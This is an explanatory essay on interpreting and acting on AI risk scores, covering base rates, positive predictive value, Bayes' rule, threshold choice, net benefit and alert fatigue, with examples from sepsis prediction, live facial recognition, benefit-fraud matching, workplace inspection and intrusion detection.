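# Acting on AI risk scores that are often wrong: base rates, thresholds, ranked lists, random inspection and alert fatigue

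## Risk scores, alerts and the two kinds of error

A risk score is a number a model gives a case to express how likely it is to be a real instance of what the organisation is looking for, such as a patient developing sepsis, an erroneous benefit claim or a login by an intruder. Hospitals, tax authorities, labour inspectorates and computer security teams all use risk scores, mostly because they have far more cases than staff to check them. The models range from logistic regression, a statistical technique much older than the current interest in AI, to deep neural networks. All of them make two kinds of error, flagging harmless cases and missing real ones. The operator is the person who receives the score and decides what to do about it, such as a nurse, caseworker, inspector or security analyst. Operators usually cannot tell from the score alone whether it is wrong.

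### From a score to an alert

The calculation normally uses records that the organisation already holds. When a patient checks in at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model uses diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate the chance that the patient will attempt suicide in the next 30 days. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the model in neurology clinics, which had no universal screening for suicide risk. The model outputs a probability, such as 3.4%, but a probability alone doesn't determine when staff should act. The team therefore set a threshold of 2%, and the software raised an alert for any score at or above it. Of the 7,732 clinic encounters in the trial, 596, or about 8%, reached the threshold.

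A threshold discards information about how high a risk is. If the threshold is 2%, patients at 2.1% and 20% trigger the same alert, while a patient at 1.9% triggers none. Some tools produce no score at all. When the UK tax authority, HMRC, compared its Child Benefit records with airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks, each claim either matched or did not. The method below for counting errors applies equally well to such matches.

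In computer security, detection software turns raw events into alerts, and a second model often screens those alerts before an analyst sees them. Some screening of this kind is hard to avoid, because some large companies' systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

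### The four outcomes

Suppose an inspectorate oversees 10,000 workplaces, of which 200 are in serious breach of safety law. The base rate, the share of all workplaces that are in serious breach, is 2%. The inspectorate's tool flags 80% of the workplaces in breach and 5% of the others. Each workplace falls into one of four cells. In the cells' names, "positive" means only that the tool raised an alert.

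| | In serious breach | Not in serious breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) | 650 |
| No alert | 40 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, but inspectorates do work this way. They can visit "only a tiny proportion" of the sites they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, and some use models to choose which sites to visit. One is the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, discusses its targeting tool in the article *The future role of big data and machine learning*. The Norwegian authority supervises over 220,000 enterprises, according to EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024). Flogard and Mengshoel's *A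 Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal* gives the results of 63,634 of the authority's inspections over about seven and a half years. If those were most of its inspections, the authority reached roughly 4% of enterprises a year.

Inspectors found at least one violation in 74% of those visits, far more than the 2% in the example, but the two figures measure different things. The Norwegian figure includes any failed question on a checklist, and it comes from workplaces that the authority mostly picked because they looked risky. The 2% includes only serious breaches, among all workplaces. The example also has a complete bottom row, which no real inspectorate has. An agency that visits only the 650 flagged workplaces can fill in the top row of the table but has to guess the rest.

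Medicine is a better place to look for a table from a real tool, because the true outcome is often known for every patient, including those the tool did not flag. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly and 164 wrongly. Of the 316 it did not flag, 296 had benign tumours and 20 had malignant ones.

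### Measuring the errors

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags. For the inspectorate it is 160 out of 200, or 80%; for ADNEX it is 414 out of 434, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags: 490 out of 9,800, or 5%, for the inspectorate, and 164 out of 460, or 36%, for ADNEX. (Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.)

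Both measures describe the tool's results for cases whose true status is known. An operator who sees an alert doesn't know whether it is real. The measure for that is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real. For the inspectorate it is 160 out of 650, just under 25%. For ADNEX it is 414 out of 578, or 72%. ADNEX flags harmless cases at seven times the inspectorate's rate, but its alerts are almost three times as likely to be right. This is mostly because the base rate is 49% among the women and 2% among the workplaces. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between the base rate and the positive predictive value.

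The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the 490 harmless workplaces that were flagged are 5% of the 9,800 harmless workplaces but about three-quarters of the 650 alerts. In their formal definition of the rate, Ndichu and colleagues also divide by the number of harmless cases, but they count only harmless alerts, because they study how to screen alerts that other software has already raised. A 5% false-positive rate at that stage would mean a very different workload from a 5% rate over all raw events.

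Positive predictive value is practical because an organisation can measure it from its own casework, by investigating the alerts and counting how many were correct. For the Child Benefit match, the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives 54% in the 2024 pilot and 38% in the first full rollout a year later, after HMRC had dropped an early check against payroll records. A model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to pick out Housing Benefit claims also did worse in use than in its pilot. The department had justified the launch with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases involved the wrong amount of benefit. Over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims turned out to be legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). These figures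 don't show either model's sensitivity, because that also depends on how many bad claims were among the cases nobody investigated.

Accuracy, the share of a tool's classifications that are correct, is close to useless when real cases are rare. The inspectorate's tool classifies 9,470 of 10,000 workplaces correctly, or 94.7%. A tool that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at about 98%.

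All the measures so far depend on where the threshold sits. Calibration and the AUROC describe the scores themselves.

A model is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out to be real, and likewise for other scores. Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than ADNEX's probabilities predicted, so a surgeon who relied on those probabilities would on average have underestimated the risk. In the Vanderbilt trial, patients had an average predicted risk of a little over 3%, which implies roughly 19 suicide attempts within 30 days among 561 people, but Walsh and colleagues recorded none. Some attempts may never have reached the hospital's records, and screening may conceivably have prevented a few, but a gap that wide suggests that the scores were too high for neurology patients.

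The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every real case above every harmless one scores 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. The name comes from a graph that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under that curve equals this chance.

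AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can have an excellent AUROC and still give unusable probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman could then reach the 10% threshold, even if her cancer were obvious.

A tool's AUROC is also only loosely related to the accuracy of its alerts at any particular threshold, as the inspectorate example shows. If each workplace in breach is paired with each harmless one, then in 76% of the pairs (80% × 95%) the workplace in breach is above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the tool has ranked them correctly. In 1% (20% × 5%) the positions are reversed, so the ranking is wrong. In the other 23% both workplaces fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. The tool's AUROC could therefore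 be anything from 0.76 to 0.99. This wide range is one reason to agree with Van Calster and colleagues that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

Positive predictive value depends on how common real cases are, but sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUROC do not. Sensitivity uses only the real cases and the false-positive rate only the harmless ones, so, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains, all three measures stay the same if only the ratio between the two groups changes. Developers can therefore quote them without saying how rare the real cases are, which an operator needs to know.

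### Alarm, list or advice

The same scores can reach an operator in different ways. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of hospital systems, lists five patterns, some of which differ mainly in who gets the message or which order form opens next. Three arrangements cover most of the differences that affect the operator's own decision.

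An alarm interrupts the operator. In hospital software, it is typically a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Amusa and colleagues describe this as the most common form of alert in real deployments.

A ranked list orders cases by score, and the operator works down from the top until time or staff run out, so the list doesn't need a threshold. The review's example is PARADE, which ranks hospital patients by their risk of harm from medication so that pharmacists know whom to see next. Many systems use both a threshold and a ranking. Security centres, for instance, often filter out the alerts that look harmless and then rank the rest. Ranking a real attack too low delays its review and may mean that analysts never reach it, whereas filtering it out removes it from their queue altogether.

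Advice appears beside a case that the operator has already opened and will decide anyway. ADNEX works this way when a woman is due for surgery and the surgeon has to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. The score is one more piece of evidence, and either a high or a low score can influence the decision.

The inspectorate could use its tool to issue 650 alerts, to rank 10,000 workplaces by risk, or to add a score to the file of a workplace that an inspector is about to visit because of a complaint.

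The choice between a pop-up and a quieter alert has a large effect on what clinicians do. In the Vanderbilt trial, every patient above the 2% threshold was eligible, and clinicians in the same clinics were randomly assigned to see either a pop-up window or only a line reading "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel. They chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 encounters with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the quiet line (4%). Clinicians recorded this choice by clicking in the alert itself, and only 63 of the 121 encounters had a documented assessment in the notes. By this stricter measure the effect is somewhat smaller, with assessments in 22% of encounters with the pop-up, against 4% with the quiet line and 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. The trial cannot show whether the additional assessments helped anyone, because neither group had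 a recorded suicide attempt.

This doesn't make an alarm the best choice in general, because it draws attention away from something else. Hospital staff in the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* judged an alert partly by whether the interruption was proportionate to how critical the matter was and to the work it interrupted.

### Who bears the errors

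A false positive first harms the person wrongly flagged, and how much depends mostly on what the organisation does next. A Norwegian labour inspection takes between one and four hours, so a blameless employer in the example might lose a morning. HMRC initially suspended payments on 23,794 Child Benefit claims and by April 2026 had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The report also mentions claimants' accounts of financial and emotional strain from the sudden loss of income. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, which makes a false match much less harmful even if the matching doesn't improve.

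A false negative harms the people the check would have protected. In the example, these are the workers at the 40 workplaces the tool missed, and in the ADNEX data they are the 20 women with cancer who scored below the threshold. This error is much less likely to be reported than a false positive, because a claimant whose payment stops will call, while a worker at a dangerous site has no way of knowing that a model scored it as safe.

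False alerts take up the operator's time. At one to four hours a visit, the 490 false alerts would take the inspectorate between 490 and 1,960 hours. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a campaign group's account of its own investigation, estimates that the Housing Benefit model led to about £4.4 million of spending on pointless checks. HMRC's staff handled over 22,500 calls about the first Child Benefit rollout. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how to weigh this time and money against a missed case. However they are weighed, the two errors are linked, because visits to safe workplaces take up time that inspectors could spend at one of the 40.

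## Base rates and what an alert is worth

The inspectorate's tool flags 80% of the workplaces in serious breach and only 5% of the others, yet three-quarters of its alerts are false. Bayes' rule explains why. An organisation with a rough idea of the base rate can also use the rule to estimate the positive predictive value before investigating any alerts.

### Bayes' rule in counts and in odds

The easiest way to apply the rule is to imagine a round number of cases. Among the inspectorate's 10,000 workplaces, with a base rate of 2%, the tool raised 160 true alerts and 490 false ones, so 24.6% of its alerts were real. If serious breaches were ten times rarer, at 0.2%, only 20 workplaces would be in breach, and the same tool would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 499 of the other 9,980, so 16 of its 515 alerts, or 3.1%, would be real. The number of false alerts would hardly change, because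 almost all the workplaces have no serious breach in either case, but the number of true alerts would fall by 90%.

As a formula, with b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same rule is simpler in odds, the ratio of real cases to harmless ones:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (s / f)

The likelihood ratio is s/f, which for the inspectorate is 80/5, or 16. At a 2% base rate, the odds are 1 to 49 before an alert and 16 to 49 after it, which is a probability of 16 in 65, or 24.6%. At a 0.2% base rate, the odds are 1 to 499 before an alert and 16 to 499 after it.

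The odds form separates the strength of the evidence (a likelihood ratio of 16) from the rarity of what the tool is meant to detect. It also makes it easy to work out how accurate a tool would need to be. For half the alerts to be real, the likelihood ratio has to equal the prior odds against a real case, which are 49 to 1 at a 2% base rate and 499 to 1 at 0.2%. A tool with 80% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6% at the 2% base rate and 0.16% at the 0.2% base rate.

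### Base-rate neglect

Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people the test flags the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones. Axelsson (1999) gives this example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and says the answer surprised him. People tend to judge by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy.

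In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind either as percentages or as whole-number counts, which they called natural frequencies. People got the right answer considerably more often with counts. McDowell and Jacobs confirmed the advantage in a 2017 meta-analysis, but most people still got the answer wrong even with counts. These experiments mostly used written puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about operators who see alerts every day and can learn how often they are right. Still, "about 1 in 30 of these is real" is probably a better label for an alert than a sensitivity and a false-positive rate.

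### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson, then a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used Bayes' rule to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate of intrusion records is then 20 in a million.

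About 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be real (its positive predictive value). With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, that figure would be 58%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, no more than 2% of alarms would be real, however sensitive the detector was.

Lowering the false-positive rate can increase the likelihood ratio far more than raising sensitivity can. Raising sensitivity from 70% to 100%, the maximum, multiplies the ratio by 1.4, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

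The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on several premises. One is the base rate, which Axelsson describes as subjective in the longer 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If the site faced twenty attempted intrusions a day instead of two, it could accept a false-positive rate ten times as high for the same predictive value.

Axelsson also assumes that an intrusion is a single event, made up of ten log records, which the detector either catches or misses. This suits a quick attack over the network. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and stays for a week leaves traces in many more events, and the detector may need to catch only one of them. Axelsson accepts that his scenario fits this kind of attack less well.

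The premise I would put most weight on testing is psychological, since it does the work of turning a predictive value into a requirement.

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, Axelsson's site would have about ten false alarms and two real ones a day, and one security officer could probably check all twelve. Axelsson thought the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He had no computer security experiments to support this, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough if officers will keep checking alarms when one in six is real.

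In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 at a useful sensitivity. A year later he compared that figure with published tests. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high, but the best of those that look for known attack patterns came close. He left open whether they would do as well on real networks, partly because some of the tests used simulated traffic.

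He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. At a company that collects ten billion events a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100,000 false alarms daily.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

Axelsson defines the "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, but elsewhere in the same articles he uses the term for the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ greatly, as in police use of live facial recognition. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and raises an alert if the similarity score reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.6 in some police systems, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

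The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) put false alerts at no more than 1 in 1,000 faces scanned and described the chance of a mistaken match as very low. The following year, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight alerts, seven of them wrong, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. That is about one false alert per 1,200 faces, within the Home Office's limit. But an officer acting on one of those alerts had a seven in eight chance of stopping the wrong person.

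The force's results have since improved greatly. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, and Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* notes that no 2026 edition has appeared. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the report gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. That is ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. SE Londoner calculates from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure matches the seven in eight at Oxford Circus, so it may rest on very few alerts.

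| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | about 1,200 | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 | 0.56% (2025) |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | about 500,000 | 100% |

The last row comes from a six-month British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, described in Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000 and produced one alert, which was false. The British Transport Police therefore had fewer false alerts per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police, but 100% of their alerts were false. One alert is far too few to estimate a rate.

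A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, had about the same number of false alerts per face. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert from more than 470,000 people. The pilot led to 37 arrests for breaches of court-imposed conditions, among other arrests. The most likely reason for the difference in arrests is that more people on the watchlist walked past the Croydon cameras, but the stations' system may also have missed some. Neither false-alert figure can be used to check this, because neither measures sensitivity.

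A correct match also doesn't always lead to an arrest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists six deployments in December 2025 and January 2026, with 42 alerts in total. The force recorded none as false, but only 14 ended in an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects to the London figures because most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Nearly all these alerts count as successes if the purpose is to identify people on a watchlist, but perhaps only a third do if it is to arrest suspects.

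The totals also don't show who was wrongly flagged. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. To compare false-positive rates between groups, it would also need to know how many people from each group walked past the cameras.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

A hospital patient may get hundreds of risk scores, whereas a passer-by is scanned only once. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 2 scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, so a four-day stay produces nearly 400 chances for a false alert.

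A sepsis model can look much less accurate when each prediction is counted separately than when each hospital stay is counted once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show this in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the model without showing staff its scores during 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system around Boston. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of the stays. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction.

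For the count by stay, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. For the count by prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, repeating this every hour, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores false alerts that a sepsis patient triggered days before falling ill. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so they had less time to trigger a false alert. But counting by prediction is also somewhat arbitrary, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false. The better unit depends on how staff respond to alerts. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest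 of their stay can reasonably count stays, but one that sends a nurse to the bedside at every alert should count predictions.

Hospitals often reduce interruptions by muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts silenced useful ones that would have come just before sepsis began.

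### Four health systems, one model

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own patients. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

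| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

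MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUROC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to develop sepsis than one in Oregon. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by the alert's likelihood ratio. That ratio was about 15 at MetroHealth and about 5 in Oregon, but sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, which more than offset the difference.

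Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. To catch 60% of cases, the Michigan hospital needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, so the Michigan hospital would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

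Using a model on a different group of patients can change its error rates as well as the base rate. At Tufts, sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the positive predictive value was lower for the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). This was because the false-positive rate was 32% among the older patients and under 1% among the younger ones. Had the model been equally good in both groups, its alerts would have been far more reliable for the older patients. To apply Bayes' rule, a hospital therefore has to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate among the patients it wants to use the model on.

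The positive predictive value also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently over 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. With thresholds chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under the definition common in research, 6.8% under the hospital quality-reporting definition and 5.9% under the public health surveillance definition. The AUROC was highest, at 0.94, for the quality-reporting definition, but only 1.2% of encounters met that definition, compared with 2.9% for the research definition.

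Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, was worse. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 11 sites in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and found an AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the four-system comparison, version 2 beat version 1 at every site and threshold. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, according to Epic's figures.

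### Alerts that arrive after staff have acted

An alert can be correct and still be worth nothing. If a doctor has already taken blood cultures and ordered antibiotics, a sepsis alert an hour later raises the positive predictive value but gives the doctor no reason to do anything differently.

This was a serious problem with version 1, which used antibiotic orders as an input and so could partly detect that a doctor already suspected infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before treatment, and version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

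Version 2 does better. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the model flagged before that point, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. Dutta and colleagues found no drop, under the research definition, when they excluded scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order. But excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent accuracy may still come from patients they were already worried about.

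The same problem arises when applying Bayes' rule. A nurse who has seen a patient's fever and falling blood pressure already puts the odds of sepsis well above the hospital average. She can't just multiply her odds by the model's likelihood ratio, because the model used the same temperature and blood pressure and she would be counting them twice. The alert should change her estimate only to the extent that it reflects information she didn't have. Whether early warnings improve patients' outcomes is a separate question that requires a trial.

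### Why a low predictive value can still be useful

An alert with a 24.6% chance of being right is still useful. An inspector who visits workplaces at random would find a serious breach on one visit in 50, while one who follows the alerts would find one on about one visit in four, or about twelve times as often. At a base rate of 0.2%, the alerts are right only 3.1% of the time, but inspectors who follow them need about 32 visits to find a breach instead of 500. The alerts improve on random visits by a slightly larger factor when breaches are rarer, even though each alert is much less likely to be right.

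The gain is smaller for the sepsis model. At Tufts, a flagged stay was about 4.4 times as likely as an average one to involve sepsis. In a hospital, it is fairer to compare the tool with the checks staff would have made without it than with random choice, because nurses and doctors already pay more attention to patients who look ill. Whether one real case in four, or one in 32, justifies the work depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed case does, which the next section covers.

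The absence of an alert needs a similar comparison. At Tufts, 98.5% of the stays without an alert were free of sepsis, but so were 96.7% of all stays. Axelsson made the same point about intrusion detection. When intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. For the inspectorate, a workplace without an alert has a 0.4% chance of being in serious breach, a real reduction from 2%. But 40 workplaces in serious breach remain among the 9,350 without an alert, and an inspector choosing at random from those 9,350 would need about 234 visits to find one.

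## Choosing the threshold

An inspectorate that finds a serious breach on one flagged visit in four has to decide whether finding it justifies the other three visits. That depends on how much a wasted visit costs and how much good it does to find a breach. Even rough estimates of both are enough to work out where to set the threshold.

### The cut-off probability

Let B be the benefit of acting on a real case and C the cost of acting on a harmless one, both compared with leaving the case alone. If a workplace has probability p of being in serious breach, a visit gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average the visit is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

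p > C / (B + C)

In odds, the condition is p / (1 − p) > C / B. Suppose the inspectorate thinks finding one serious breach is worth nine wasted visits, so B = 9 and C = 1. The cut-off is then 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the same 10% cut-off for prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

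B is the difference the action makes, which may be much smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients whose risk is above 10% should take it, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the cut-off would be 5%. For a sepsis alert that arrives after treatment has begun, B is close to zero.

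*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the rule to computer security. It assigns a loss of 10 to a missed attack and 1 to a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 1/11, or 9.1%. This assumes no loss from investigating a real attack. If every investigation carries a loss of 1, B falls from 10 to 9 and the cut-off rises to 10%.

The rule can also be used to work out the ratio of B to C that a given threshold implies. The 2% threshold in Vanderbilt's suicide-risk trial makes sense if assessing one patient who would otherwise attempt suicide is worth 49 unnecessary assessments. A threshold of 50%, a common default in classification software, makes sense only if B and C are equal.

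### The same rule in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell a signal from background noise, has an equivalent rule that works with likelihood ratios. The ratio it uses is the one exactly at the threshold: how many times more common that score is among real cases than among harmless ones. As Botzer, Meyer and colleagues explain in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), the best threshold is the score at which this ratio, written β, satisfies

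β = ((1 − b) / b) × (C / B)

where b is the base rate. The formula follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, because at the cut-off the odds after seeing the score equal C / B.

With B = 9 and C = 1, the inspectorate needs a likelihood ratio of at least 49/9, or 5.4, to justify a visit at a base rate of 2%. At 0.2%, it needs at least 499/9, or 55. Its alerts taken together have a likelihood ratio of 16, so they justify visits at 2% but not at 0.2%.

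The formula C / (B + C) omits the base rate because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If breaches become ten times rarer, a tool with up-to-date probabilities can keep its 10% threshold, and fewer workplaces will reach it. A tool that outputs only a raw score from 0 to 100 will need a higher threshold.

### Net benefit

To judge a threshold by its results, the inspectorate can add up the true alerts and subtract the false ones, weighted by how much they matter. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced this measure, net benefit, because measures of accuracy do not address the consequences of decisions. For n cases and a cut-off t:

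net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight t / (1 − t) equals C / B. At a cut-off of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. With a base rate of 2%, the inspectorate gets 160 true and 490 false alerts among 10,000 workplaces, and the net benefit is 0.016 − 0.049/9, or about +0.011. With a base rate of 0.2%, it gets 16 true and 499 false alerts, and the net benefit is 0.0016 − 0.0499/9, or about −0.004.

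| Base rate | Visit flagged workplaces | Visit every workplace | Visit none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.011 | −0.089 | 0 |
| 0.2% | −0.004 | −0.109 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of +0.011 is equivalent to finding about 106 breaches among the 10,000 workplaces with no wasted visits. At the lower base rate, the inspectorate would do better to raise no alerts than to follow these. Visiting every workplace is much worse in both rows, because almost all the visits would be wasted.

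When real cases are common, it is harder for a risk score to do better than acting on everyone. At a 10% cut-off, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for treating every woman in the data as if she had cancer. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating 13 more cancers among the 894 women, with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs. At a 2% base rate, following the inspectorate's alerts is better than visiting everyone or nobody for any cut-off between about 0.4% and 25%. Below that range it is best to visit everyone, and above it to visit nobody. The upper limit is the positive predictive value, 24.6%, because an alert isn't worth following if its probability of being right is below the cut-off.

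A positive net benefit doesn't show that the threshold is the best one. The 24.6% is an average over all 650 alerts, whereas the cut-off applies to each one. Suppose the 300 lowest-scoring alerts include only 15 breaches, or 5%. Raising the threshold to exclude them would miss those 15 breaches but avoid 285 wasted visits, which is worth as much as finding about 32 breaches. Net benefit would rise from 0.0106 to 0.0122. At the 0.2% base rate, a higher threshold might also leave a few alerts worth following.

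### When a score of 10% is not a risk of 10%

The cut-off is a probability, so it can be used as the threshold for the tool's scores only if those scores are calibrated among the organisation's own cases. The Vanderbilt scores were probably too high for neurology patients, so staff may have been accepting far more than 49 unnecessary assessments for each useful one.

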